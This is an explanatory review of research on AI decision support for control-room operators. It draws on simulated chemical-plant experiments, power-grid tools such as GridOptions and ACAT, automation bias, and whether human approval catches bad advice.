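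A chatbot can also comment on a person's own plan. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) describes an experiment in which people chose investment funds for a client. One language-model tool recommended funds. The other asked people for their own plan and reasons, then commented on what they might have missed. People with the second tool built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades.

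Preferences were evenly split, however. The recommendations gave people more new ideas, and those who had already settled on a plan found it hard to use comments that did not fit it. Operators may also not have time to write a full plan. The software might be able to respond to a rough idea, such as "open Line D", before the operator commits to a plan.

### Lists, highlights and filters also steer people

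Operators can easily treat a ranked list as a single recommendation. The recommendation version of the pilots' display was a ranked option set, since it marked up to three airports, but six of the eight pilots who used it chose the top one. In the targeting experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, wrong advice could do more harm than wrong information even when the advice came as a list of options.

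Miller warns that showing a probability for each option could cause the same fixation and suggests highlighting a group of likely options without ranking them. Some support for such shortlists comes from an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues (2024), cited by Kornowicz, in which people classified images more accurately when they saw the software's most likely answers as a set.

No list is completely neutral, though, because one option has to come first. The plain table put the nearest airports at the top, and pilots in a hurry often considered only the first row. Designers can at least sort by something operators understand, such as flight time or the load on Line A. Operators then know why an option is at the top and can sort the list another way.

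GridOptions, a tool for power grids, offers operators several remedies, but any such tool may omit the best one. If the software never considers bringing in power from a neighbouring area, comparing the other remedies for Line A, however carefully, will not reveal that option. One precaution is to exclude very little. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool by Lindvall and colleagues that directs pathologists to parts of a tissue image that might contain a tumour, without showing how likely a tumour is. Its designers set it to miss as few tumours as possible. This gives pathologists more harmless regions to inspect, but if they find nothing in the parts it selects, they can be fairly sure that the rest is clear.

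Evidence for and against an option can also share the recommendation's errors. Because the model wrongly includes Line C, an evaluative tool would count "Line A falls to 98%" in favour of moving 110 MW, when the true figure is 103.5%. It might list the fuel cost as a reason against the move, which would be correct but wouldn't help the operator find the error. Continuous support could do better if it had shown the zero flow on Line C all afternoon, but not if it gave only a summary that left out that reading.

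Considering more options usually takes longer, as the word puzzles showed. Continuous support partly avoids this by moving some of the thinking to a quieter time. It is also the only alternative here that was tested with trained operators under time pressure, in the engine failure and heart attack scenarios. The experiments on evaluative AI and shared context used members of the public, and those on shared context had no time limit. The factory managers had generous time limits and no visible countdown, and the study of drone alerts was an audit after the event. Even for continuous support, the only scenario that revealed over-reliance was the Hamburg closure, where the pilots had plenty of time.

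## What have simulated plant control rooms shown about AI advice?

In a simulated formaldehyde plant, students with AI advice began dealing with two fairly simple faults much sooner than students with on-screen procedures. The advice gave no clear advantage with the hardest fault. The students with AI advice also seemed to know less about the plant, although the researchers did not ask both groups the same questions.

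Several papers report these results, but they all draw on one experiment, so their agreement doesn't mean that anyone has replicated the results. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the full design, with 92 participants in four groups. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compares two of the groups, and *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) examines the same two in more detail. Two papers from 2025 reanalyse data from 41 and 87 of the participants.

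### The plant and the four groups

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde by reacting methanol with air. Participants had an overview screen, a screen with detailed diagrams of each section, and a support screen with the alarm list and trend graphs. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. After a short video and 30 to 45 minutes of training, each participant worked through three faults in the same order, with 15 to 18 minutes for each fault.

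In the first fault, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails. Nitrogen stops flowing in while the pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the pressure drops and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly and reduce the pump power while it starts. In the third, the cooling fails and sets off a flood of alarms. Only a field operator can repair it, so the control room operator has to call the supervisor and then keep the reactor from overheating until the 18 minutes are up.

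The four groups had different support:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paper | All white | Paper | No |
| Prioritised paper | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| On-screen | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| AI | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Each group had one more kind of support than the group before it, so comparing the AI group with the on-screen group shows the effect of adding the advice. The on-screen group's written procedures also told operators what to do, but operators had to find the right procedure and work through its troubleshooting steps, while the AI group received a short list of actions for the current state of the plant. The comparison therefore does not test a recommendation against information-only output.

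### How the software chose its advice

The software's main component is a dynamic influence diagram, a probabilistic model that includes the plant's physics, the operator's possible actions and the cost of accidents. It looks for readings that do not fit together, using the measure

conf = ln [*P*(*e*₁) × … × *P*(*e*ₙ) / *P*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ)]

The numerator is how often the readings *e*₁ to *e*ₙ would occur together if they were unrelated, and the denominator is how often they should occur together according to the model. A positive result means the combination is suspiciously rare.

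Suppose (with invented numbers) that the nitrogen controller is in automatic mode 95% of the time, the flow is low 1.95% of the time, and both are true 0.95% of the time. If they were unrelated, both would be true 0.95 × 1.95% = 1.85% of the time. The conflict measure is ln(1.85/0.95) = 0.67, so the software reports a conflict. It then tests whether a fault would explain the readings. A broken control valve has a prior probability of 1%, and automatic mode, low flow and a broken valve occur together 0.86% of the time, compared with 0.0185% if they were unrelated. The measure falls to ln(0.0185/0.86) = −3.8, so the broken valve resolves the conflict.

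The model then predicts the plant's condition for each of the next ten minutes and compares the possible actions by their expected cost. A tank explosion counts as about $1 million, for example, so an action that leaves a 2% chance of one has an expected cost of $20,000 from explosions alone.

The model works with ranges instead of exact values. For the first fault, it recommends a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres per hour. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in the simulator), narrows this to 5.6. As a safeguard, the system shows the operator the exact figure only if it lies within the model's range. The screen also names the fault and its possible consequences, which makes the recommendation somewhat transparent.

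### Faster reactions, but not in every fault

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 21 people from each of the two groups. The times below are averages in seconds from the start of the fault:

| | On-screen group | AI group | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault 1: first switch to manual control | 276 | 107 | < .01 |
| Fault 1: setting the nitrogen valve | 339 | 259 | .07 |
| Fault 2: first switch to manual control | 267 | 63 | < .01 |
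| Fault 2: switching to the backup supply | 361 | 155 | < .01 |
| Fault 3: first switch to manual control | 190 | 117 | .14 |

In the first two faults, the AI group took its first action two or three minutes sooner, which is a large gain when the pressure in a tank is falling. Some of that gain probably came from earlier detection. According to Abbas and colleagues, the software could report the cause of a fault before any alarm sounded, while the on-screen group had no such warning. An alert that the nitrogen flow was too low for automatic mode, with no recommendation, might have saved much of the same time. A fifth group given only that alert would have shown how much the recommendation added.

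For the third fault, Mietkiewicz and colleagues also give an average "response time" of 788 seconds for the on-screen group and 680 seconds for the AI group. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) call this measure survival time and define it as the time of the operator's last action before the temperature spikes, so longer is better. If the 2024 paper used the same definition, the AI group did slightly worse, though the difference was not significant (*p* = .08). Ratings of overall performance in this fault did not differ between the groups (*p* = 1.00).

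The advice may have helped less in the third fault because the recommended cooling temperature kept changing. The operator had to follow it while dealing with a flood of alarms, whereas in the first fault the operator could set one valve and wait. Abbas and colleagues found that the AI group became less accurate and reported more workload in the third fault. They suggest letting the software control the temperature once the operator agrees. This makes sense for a task that needs constant small corrections, and it would free the operator's attention, as automatic classification did in the second submarine experiment. But people in that experiment were also less likely to notice when the automation failed.

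Colouring the alarms, a much simpler change, did help with the third fault. *Managing the unexpected* compares the two groups that used paper procedures and finds that people with coloured alarms made fewer errors (*p* = .03) and kept the reactor stable for longer (*p* = .002), but set the cooling less accurately. The study makes about 30 such comparisons for each pair of groups, so one or two could be significant by chance. Moving the procedures from paper to screen made little difference. For a control room with frequent alarm floods, better alarm priorities may therefore be a more useful first investment than AI advice.

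### Did workload fall?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues say in their abstract that the software reduced workload, but their questionnaire results give little support for this. Participants rated six aspects of workload after each fault. The overall score did not differ between the groups (*p* = .59), and neither did mental demand, time pressure or effort. Only frustration was lower in the AI group (*p* = .04). If the software had no effect and the seven measures were independent, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one *p*-value below .05.

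Pupil size gives somewhat better evidence, because pupils tend to widen with mental effort. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) reports an average pupil diameter during the critical alarm of about 3.3 mm in the AI group and between 3.5 and 3.6 mm in the on-screen group (*p* = .003). The analysis appears to treat each person's three runs as if they came from three different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The AI group's pulse was also lower, at 72 to 74 beats per minute compared with 80 to 83, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for each person's resting rate (*p* = .15). Skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly either.

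Light also changes pupil size. *Comparing Two Control Room Intervention Procedure Formats* (Amazu, Demichela and colleagues, 2024) reports that four people using on-screen procedures had much smaller pupils than four using paper, and notes that screen brightness could be the reason. Brightness is less of a problem when comparing the AI and on-screen groups because their screens were similar, but the two groups looked at different parts of the screen.

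Even if the smaller pupils do reflect less effort, less effort isn't necessarily good. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the AI group may have found the task less demanding or less engaging. A less engaged operator could be slower to notice that the advice is wrong.

### Did the AI group know less about the plant?

In the eye-tracking data, the advice appeared to narrow what people looked at. Abbas and colleagues report that the AI group looked at each point longer and made smaller, slower eye movements. During the critical alarm, the group looked more at the suggestion box and controls than at the procedures. It also opened fewer of the detailed plant diagrams. This was efficient while the advice was right, but an operator who skips those diagrams could miss a reading that shows the advice is wrong.

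The researchers measured situation awareness with both SART, in which people rate themselves, and a version of SPAM, in which an observer asks questions during the task. The groups' self-ratings did not differ significantly on any of the ten items. The AI group scored significantly lower on the observer's questions overall, and on two of the three individually.

This version of SPAM scored the quality of each answer from 1 to 5, instead of timing it as usual. The AI group's questions also came at different times, the first as early as the second minute, according to Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. An even bigger problem is that the wording differed:

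| Stage | Other groups | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | Which of these alarms should be checked first, and why? | What is the AI system's advice about? |
| Planning | Why did this alarm go off, and what do you intend to do? | What was the suggestion about, and was it clear what to do and why? |
| After acting | What will now change in the plant, and why? | The same question |

The first two questions were about the software for the AI group and about the plant for the other groups, so a difference in scores on them is hard to interpret. The third question was the same for everyone, and the AI group also scored significantly lower on it. This is the experiment's best evidence that people with AI advice understood less about what they were doing, but it is not conclusive because the observers knew each person's group and may have unintentionally scored the groups differently.

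A plausible reason for such a loss is that the software's advice left out the troubleshooting steps. Operators following a written procedure use those steps to find out what has failed. Mietkiewicz and colleagues likewise suggest that people who use the procedures take longer but understand the situation better.

The papers do not describe this result consistently. Abbas and colleagues say in their abstract and conclusion that the software increased awareness, but in their results and discussion they say it was lower. Their data show lower scores. They also found that people who followed the advice more closely had higher awareness scores. This may not mean that relying on the software keeps operators informed, because two of the three questions were about the advice itself, so anyone who had read it carefully would naturally score well.

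### Why some participants ignored good advice

*Lessons Learnt* reports that many people in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure. The AI's advice overlapped with the procedures, and people who tried to follow both sometimes got confused and thought the two conflicted. They then tended to stop using the AI. Several people didn't notice the AI's suggestion at first, and some who followed it skipped an important step by accident.

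These are cases of under-reliance, since the advice was good. They show that adding a recommendation to a control room that already has procedures gives the operator two sets of instructions, and the operator must work out whether they agree. Marking each recommended action with the matching procedure step might help, because the operator could then see which steps the software had skipped.

People can report high trust in an AI without having relied on it much. One participant mostly ignored the AI, used the procedures and failed to control the plant, but then rated their trust in the AI highly. Abbas and colleagues think the participant had concluded that following the advice would have worked better.

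Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the advice at first and letting operators ask for it when they cannot solve a problem themselves. This would keep an automatic suggestion from influencing the operator's first idea. But it would remove the early warning that probably produced much of the time saved, and operators may not ask for help with a problem they haven't noticed. A compromise would be to report the fault immediately but show the recommended action only when the operator asks. In the flight-planning experiment, however, pilots made similar final choices whether the software's suggestion appeared automatically or on request, so the benefit of waiting is uncertain.

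### Would trained operators react the same way?

The students had less than an hour to learn about the plant, so they had good reason to want instructions. An operator with ten years' experience might recognise the failed nitrogen supply at once and save much less time by using the advice. Such an operator would also know more about the plant and be better able to check the advice. The licensed nuclear crews' response times did not differ significantly between degrees of procedure automation, but those crews handled different faults with a different kind of software.

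In an earlier experiment by Hsieh and colleagues (2012), described by Abbas and colleagues, 32 graduate students used software that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. The software reduced errors and decision time by 25% each, and lowered mental workload. This experiment did not measure situation awareness either, so it cannot show whether the students decided faster but understood the event less well.

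The formaldehyde experiment also could not measure over-reliance, because the software never gave participants seriously wrong advice. The closest case was the second fault, when the software first identified the control valve as the cause and then corrected the diagnosis about ten seconds later. Abbas and colleagues treated the recommended settings as ideal and counted any departure from them as human error. That is reasonable in a simulator where the advice is known to be good, but in a real plant it would count an operator's correct rejection of a bad recommendation as an error.

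The researchers also did not take the software away, so they could not measure return-to-manual performance. They could measure it fairly easily by giving both groups a fourth fault without AI advice. If the AI group had learned less about the plant during the first three faults, it should do worse than the on-screen group. This would also test the awareness result without relying on an observer's scores.

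The short runs also don't test vigilance or complacency. Each fault began one minute into the run, and participants knew that something would go wrong. A process operator may work several quiet shifts before a fault like these occurs, using software that has been right every time so far. Eighteen minutes of correct advice is too little to measure how often that operator would still check it.

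## What is known about AI advice in power grid control rooms?

Researchers know very little about how AI advice affects working grid operators. Control room operators at the Dutch transmission company TenneT use software that proposes ways to prevent overloads, and they find it easy to use. But no published experiment appears to have compared the effects of information-only output and recommendations on working grid operators. The evidence consists of a usability evaluation with eight operators, trials of a prototype with one engineer, several design proposals and some opinion surveys.

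### How GridOptions finds its plans

TenneT's tool, GridOptions, relieves overloaded lines by changing the connections inside substations. In a substation, lines and transformers connect to thick conductors called busbars, and a switch called a busbar coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation into two separate points, so power takes different routes through the grid. This costs almost nothing, whereas paying power stations to change their output can be expensive. The difficulty is the huge number of possible combinations of open and closed couplers.

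Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version, which covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch grid where new solar parks have changed the usual flows. The software plans the next day during the evening before, when operators check whether the grid will be secure. It can take about an hour, and it works in five steps:

1. It calculates the flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations at every time step, both with all equipment in service and after each single failure. At most three couplers may be open at once.
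2. It keeps the arrangements that stay within limits for long periods. It picks the longest-lasting one first, then looks at the time step that the fewest chosen arrangements cover, and repeats the search there.
3. It links these arrangements into plans for the whole day. Each plan has a cost, which is a weighted sum of the line loads, the number of open couplers and the amount of switching. Nobody has fixed how much extra switching a lower load is worth, so the software draws many sets of weights at random and keeps several of the cheapest plans for each.
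4. It groups the plans by the substations they switch and picks a few from each group, such as the plan with the lowest load and the plan with the least switching. This leaves 20 to 30 plans.
5. It recalculates the flows for these plans with the more exact simulator that TenneT uses in daily operation.

The third step can overlook a good compromise. Suppose there are only three plans (the numbers are invented):

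| Plan | Highest line load after a single failure | Number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 4 |
| Q | 98% | 2 |
| R | 104% | 0 |

Plan Q removes the overload with half as much switching as P, so an operator might well prefer it, but no set of weights gives it the lowest total penalty. If each percentage point of load adds *a* to the penalty and each switch adds *b*, then the penalties are 90*a* + 4*b* for P, 98*a* + 2*b* for Q and 104*a* for R. The average for P and R is 97*a* + 2*b*, which is always lower than the penalty for Q, so at least one of those two plans must have a lower penalty than Q. GridOptions may still find a plan like Q because it keeps runners-up as well as the plan with the lowest penalty, but this is not guaranteed.

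A newer method avoids the problem by listing every plan worth considering. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, score each plan on its highest load after a failure, the most couplers it opens at once, the number of switches, and the hours spent away from the normal arrangement. They drop a plan only if another is at least as good on all four scores and better on at least one. To make this feasible, they treat consecutive hours with the same arrangement as a single block. For a very congested day on the Dutch grid, the method produced the full list in under three minutes once the flows had been calculated. The list included plans with little switching and no overloads that an evolutionary search, which improves plans by repeated variation and selection, had missed. The paper does not compare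 the method with GridOptions.

Even this list is complete only within the limits its designers set. It includes only coupler switching, so it would never include moving generation to a plant in the city. It is also calculated as if the forecast were certain, as the flight-planning software's routes were when it sent pilots between two thunderstorms.

### Choosing a plan at TenneT

Operators see a table that shows, for each plan and time step, the highest line load with and without a failure, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values past a warning threshold. From the table, operators can open a list of individual line loads or a drawing of the switches in a substation. In one example, switching two substations in the morning removed the day's overloads at all but one time step. Fairly simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines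 by 10–20%.

GridOptions presents an option set. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, classify it as evaluative AI because it offers evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. That label fits only partly, because Miller's proposal lets people pick their own idea and ask for the evidence about it, whereas GridOptions shows the consequences of plans already on its list. *GridOptions Tool* mentions that interactive calculations could be added later to let operators explore other actions.

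The order in which operators use the tool may matter as much as the number of options. Recordings of three operators show that they first looked at the default plan, in which all couplers stay closed. They brought up the other plans only after they had found the congested hours, checked which equipment was overloaded and decided that something had to be done. They therefore formed a view of the problem before seeing any solution, unlike the pilots who received a suggested route as soon as the case appeared.

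In its first deployment, GridOptions gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans, with flows recalculated for each day's forecast. The developers would update the list perhaps once a month, after discussing new plans with the operators. They did this partly because of computing time and partly because they worried that unfamiliar plans each evening would overload operators, who need to understand a plan thoroughly before they use it. Familiar plans are easier to check, for the same reason that pilots with experience of wing ice can recognise a command that does not fit. However, a fixed list is most likely to lack a good plan on an unusual day, when operators most need one.

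All eight senior operators who used GridOptions took part in the evaluation. Each answered a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Three of them later did larger tasks and rated workload and usability.

| Measure | Operators | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the small tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust and acceptance | 8 | 69 |
| Usability | 3 | 92 |
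| Workload | 3 | 0 |
| Match between actual and intended use | 3 | 100 |

No operator failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. The operators had little experience with AI and were neutral about relying on it, but positive about its potential to support their work.

The usability ratings are limited evidence because the evaluators chose two of the three raters for doing especially well in the small tasks, although they added a third who had done less well as a check. A workload score of zero probably reflects the test conditions more than the tool, since the operators worked one at a time without an emergency. It is also a poor baseline because no later version could score lower.

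More importantly, the evaluation did not compare the software's output with any other output, and it included no case in which the software proposed a poor plan. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that further tests should examine whether operators can detect and handle such cases. They say the design mitigates over-reliance and under-reliance, which is a reason for building the tool this way, but they have not tested that claim. A test with eight people would settle only part of the question. If all eight rejected a bad plan, as many as 31% of similar operators could still accept it, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance that all eight would reject it (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

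### One engineer and a neural network

The AI-based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, gives operators a recommendation instead of a set of options. When contingency analysis shows that a failure would break a limit, ACAT compares the current pattern of demand and generation with known stable states of the grid and works out a sequence of actions that would lead to one of them. A neural network trained on simulated cases checks whether the sequence would cause new problems. The operator reads the sequence as text on a large monitor.

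The laboratory tested ACAT in a replica control room with a standard model grid of 118 nodes. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) reports seven scenarios that one pilot participant solved both with and without ACAT. The companion paper, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), also had one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate who had worked for several power companies. The two papers describe the same procedure and seem to report the same trials, so they should not count as two studies.

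The researchers recorded how long the engineer took, how much he changed the grid (the "action penalty") and whether any limits were still broken at the end. They also monitored his heart rate and asked him about trust and workload. The order of the trials is clear for these five scenarios:

| Scenario | Which trial came first | Time without ACAT | Time with ACAT | Action penalty without ACAT | Action penalty with ACAT |
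|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line loss that risks voltage collapse | With ACAT | 605 s | 721 s | 448 | 592 |
| Line loss that could cause a blackout | With ACAT | 560 s | 746 s | 565 | 876 |
| Transformer loss with voltage collapse | With ACAT | 289 s | 148 s | 203 | 370 |
| Line loss with overloads elsewhere | With ACAT | 417 s | 630 s | 568 | 491 |
| Transformer loss with an overload | Without ACAT | 468 s | 918 s | 369 | 182 |

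He was slower with ACAT in four of the five scenarios. Practice could explain some of this, because he had usually solved the scenario with ACAT before trying it without. Practice could equally explain the last row, where he made about half as many changes with ACAT but had already solved the same problem. Wenskovitch and colleagues treat that scenario as evidence that ACAT objectively helped him. The fourth row is better evidence, because he used ACAT first and still made fewer changes to the grid with it. Each cell records one trial by one person, so neither result can show how ACAT would affect operators in general.

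The trials of ACAT help explain why an expert engineer ignored its advice. ACAT identified places by node number, while operators know substations by name, so the engineer had to translate each instruction. He said interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem himself. ACAT also recommended cutting off customers too often and never suggested switching lines or starting idle power stations. The engineer solved every scenario without cutting off anyone. Rejecting the advice was therefore often sensible and does not count as under-reliance.

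His trust ratings fit this explanation. In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than the written procedures on every scale, with averages of about 2 out of 5 for ACAT and 3 for the procedures. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that making such a system more transparent may not be enough, and that its advice must also improve. For example, a clear explanation of why ACAT recommended cutting off a town would not have made the action acceptable.

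A different kind of human error occurred in one trial of the voltage-collapse scenario with the lost transformer. With ACAT's advice available, the engineer found a complete solution on the practice console, but he left out one step, switching a reactor (a device that lowers voltage), when he moved to the console representing the real grid. He was confident that fewer actions would be enough, but limits were still violated. Software that compared his actions with the tested plan could have caught the omission without recommending anything.

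*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) reports on experiments with operations engineering staff and an AI recommender of the same type. In 83% of scenarios, a person using the tool adjusted the grid less than the tool alone would have. In 57%, a person using the tool did as well as or better than a person working without it. Adding a person to the software thus improved results much more reliably than adding the software to a person. The 83% could be five scenarios out of six and the 57% four out of seven, so these results may come partly or wholly from the same trials.

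### Designs for a two-way exchange

Both tools give the operator suggestions but accept little input in return. The French transmission company RTE has worked on a broader assistant. According to *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), operators solving a problem mostly explore solutions by hand and then check them in a simulator, with little other help. The proposed assistant would combine the separate tools, manage demands on the operator's attention and exchange information with the operator over several rounds.

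As part of this line of work, Antoine Marot of RTE and colleagues proposed that the software warn operators in advance when it has low confidence in its actions, so that they have time to get back into the loop (described in Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*). But operators would then rely on the absence of a warning, and software with a faulty model, as in the Line C case, would probably not warn them.

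At TenneT, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, designed ways for operators to steer the search for a plan. They first listened to senior and regional operators think aloud in two control room sessions. Forecasts become more certain as an event approaches, but the time to act runs out, so the researchers proposed a different form of output for each stage:

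| When | What the operator does | What the software returns |
|---|---|---|
| Day ahead | Compares diverging forecasts and looks for a plan that suits more than one | Families of plans, each tested against the other forecasts |
| Same day | Fixes the parts of a plan that look sound and asks for alternatives for the rest | A set of plans to use in steps as conditions change |
| Real time | Limits the search, for example to one region and to under five minutes | Results from which the operator adopts one plan |

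This fits the evidence from aviation that a recommended action is most useful when there is no time to compare alternatives. It also lets operators guide the search with their own idea before they see the software's answer, but that idea may be wrong. For example, if the best remedy is in the city, an operator who tells the software to search only in the north will not learn of it.

The 2026 paper develops these patterns as designs and sketches a screen for them, but does not measure how operators perform with it. Koster's (2025) thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, on which the paper is based, adds expert feedback on the final design. Experts can identify impractical features, but their feedback does not measure how often an operator would accept a bad plan at the end of a long shift.

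AI4REALNET, a European research project on electricity, railways and air traffic, combines several of these ideas. Its researchers want software to explain its output, let people explore a problem, prompt them to think or contribute, and, more unusually, show them patterns in their own decisions. For example, an operator might learn that they nearly always choose the first plan in the table.

LF Energy's *AINETUS* describes open-source software that grew out of the project, with contributions from RTE and TenneT. The software is meant to give grid operators recommendations with explanations and uncertainty estimates. LF Energy lists it at the "sandbox" stage, and its public roadmap is still in preparation. The project's report to the European Commission for the year to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetwOrk operation*, sets out 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios, and procedures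 for assessing workload, trust and user experience. It describes these as preparations for testing and gives no results from operators.

Researchers have also begun to apply language models to grid studies. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents a first step towards software agents that turn an engineer's request into simulation runs and summarise the results. The paper outlines how to evaluate such agents and lists reliability and trust among the open problems. Such a summary could mislead an engineer by leaving out an important simulation run, even if it recommended no action.

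A benchmarking report from NESO, the electricity system operator for Great Britain, finds that the optimisation tools already on the market have user interfaces that are underdeveloped for control rooms. The tools are also not integrated with the systems that operators use to monitor and control the grid. Operators would therefore have to transfer information between screens, and the optimiser could be working from an outdated list of open and closed breakers.

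### What operators expect from automation

Operators seem to want more automation but worry about how it will affect their work. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, received answers from 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators said that balancing supply and demand now takes more active work because generation varies more, and they regarded automation as essential. They were also concerned about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Some were hesitant because they had already dealt with too many tools and with outdated systems.

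Those doubts affect how trust scores can be interpreted. An operator may distrust a new tool because earlier ones were a nuisance, and a better explanation of the new tool's reasoning would not remove that doubt. In a related case, the developers of GridOptions did not assume that operators who were used to software that finds overloads would trust software that also proposes solutions.

*Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025) includes interviews with a wider group of experts in power production and transmission. Grid work has recently moved from monitoring towards action, but the thesis reports that people expect automation to make it more passive again, which would cause difficulties when a system fails. It recommends regular training so that operators can still run the grid by hand. It also predicts that some of their skills will shift towards understanding algorithms and dealing with software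 faults.

Nordic operators have traditionally activated one type of reserve power mostly by telephone, but the grid companies are automating this so that software can call on the reserves by itself. The market is also moving from hourly to 15-minute trading periods, which gives operators four times as many periods to balance. That is a good reason to automate the calls, but an operator who no longer makes them may lose a routine source of knowledge about which power stations can respond.

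Fifteen answers from self-selected respondents cannot show how common these opinions are. Opinions about future tools are also weak evidence of how operators will behave, because people do not always act in line with what they say. For example, the pilots who said that a fire message was not enough to diagnose a fire had just shut down an engine because of one.

### Measuring operators during training

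Training exercises may be the most practical place to run the missing comparison, since operators already spend time in simulators. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes exercises at PNNL with operators from four utilities, none of which involved AI advice. A trainer assessed three levels of situation awareness by asking operators what had changed, what state the system was in and what would happen next, then rated their answers from 1 to 5. The operators also kept talking about what they would do and what might get in the way, so a score for awareness alone missed much of their thinking.

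The next round of training will also record which displays operators open after an event, and in what order. The researchers compare this record with an ideal sequence. Content accuracy is

*TP* / (*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* counts the ideal steps that the operator took, *FP* the unnecessary steps and *FN* the missing ones. Order accuracy is the longest run of shared steps in the right order (other steps may come between them), divided by the number of shared steps.

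Suppose the ideal sequence for the Line A problem is alarm list, network diagram, line flows, contingency results. An operator opens the alarm list, the contingency results, the network diagram and the generation display. Three steps match, one is unnecessary and one is missing, so content accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. Two of the three shared steps are in the right order, which gives 67%. The operator skipped the line flows, which would have shown the zero on Line C.

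Researchers can calculate these scores even when operators have no advice to accept or reject, so they could use them to compare a forecast with a recommendation. They could show one group the forecast and the other the recommendation, give both the same false breaker position, and see whether the recommendation makes operators less likely to open the line flows. However, the ideal sequence is a matter of judgement, and an experienced operator who takes a sensible shortcut would lose points.

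PNNL is also developing training in AI for people without a technical background. In one exercise, trainees study examples that a model classified correctly and incorrectly, and try to learn how they differ. This could help with the main difficulty in the laboratory studies, where people knew roughly how often an aid was wrong but could not tell which outputs to doubt.

### Does human approval catch bad advice?

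Official guidance relies heavily on operators being able to reject AI advice. In 2024, NERC, the North American reliability organisation, published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations. In it, NERC discusses different modes of operation for such software and says that operators should have the final say. It also warns that operators may get into the habit of pressing "OK".

Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses the same danger. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, including with systems that supply "information or recommendations" for human decisions. The law therefore treats information-only output as a possible source of the bias too. This is consistent with the icing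 experiment, in which a false status display also led pilots into stalls.

The EU AI Act counts AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. An automatic system that prevents cascading failures would be a clear candidate, but a tool for choosing the next day's switching plan is a less obvious one. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* nevertheless assumes that AI for power grids must provide for human oversight. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on these high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest, so companies need to check the current law for the binding date.

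People who are allowed to overrule software do not always use that right well. The students in Skitka's study were free to ignore the aid but followed most of its wrong instructions. Teaching students about such errors, which is close to what Article 14 describes, only partly helped.

Requiring operators to approve plans can also do harm, because they sometimes reject good ones. As an invented example, suppose software proposes 100 plans, two of them bad, and the operator rejects 40% of the bad plans and 5% of the good ones. On average, the operator stops 0.8 bad plans and 4.9 good ones. The approval step is then worthwhile only if stopping a bad plan prevents more than about six times the harm caused by rejecting a good one. On a power grid it often will, since rejecting a good plan may only mean paying for extra generation, while a bad plan could overload a line. But a company can't make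 this calculation without knowing how often its operators reject each kind of plan.

How a plan is carried out may affect those rates. With GridOptions, people make every decision and carry out every action. An operator may have to give switching instructions by telephone, which gives colleagues or substation staff a chance to object. A button that carries out the whole plan at once would remove that chance, even though the operator formally approves the plan in both cases.

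Companies can't tell from a log of approvals or completed grid assessments whether the operator checked anything. They could learn more by including some plans with known faults in simulator exercises and recording how many faulty plans and how many good ones operators reject. The faulty plans would need to be rare, because operators who expect one in every exercise will check more carefully than they do at work.
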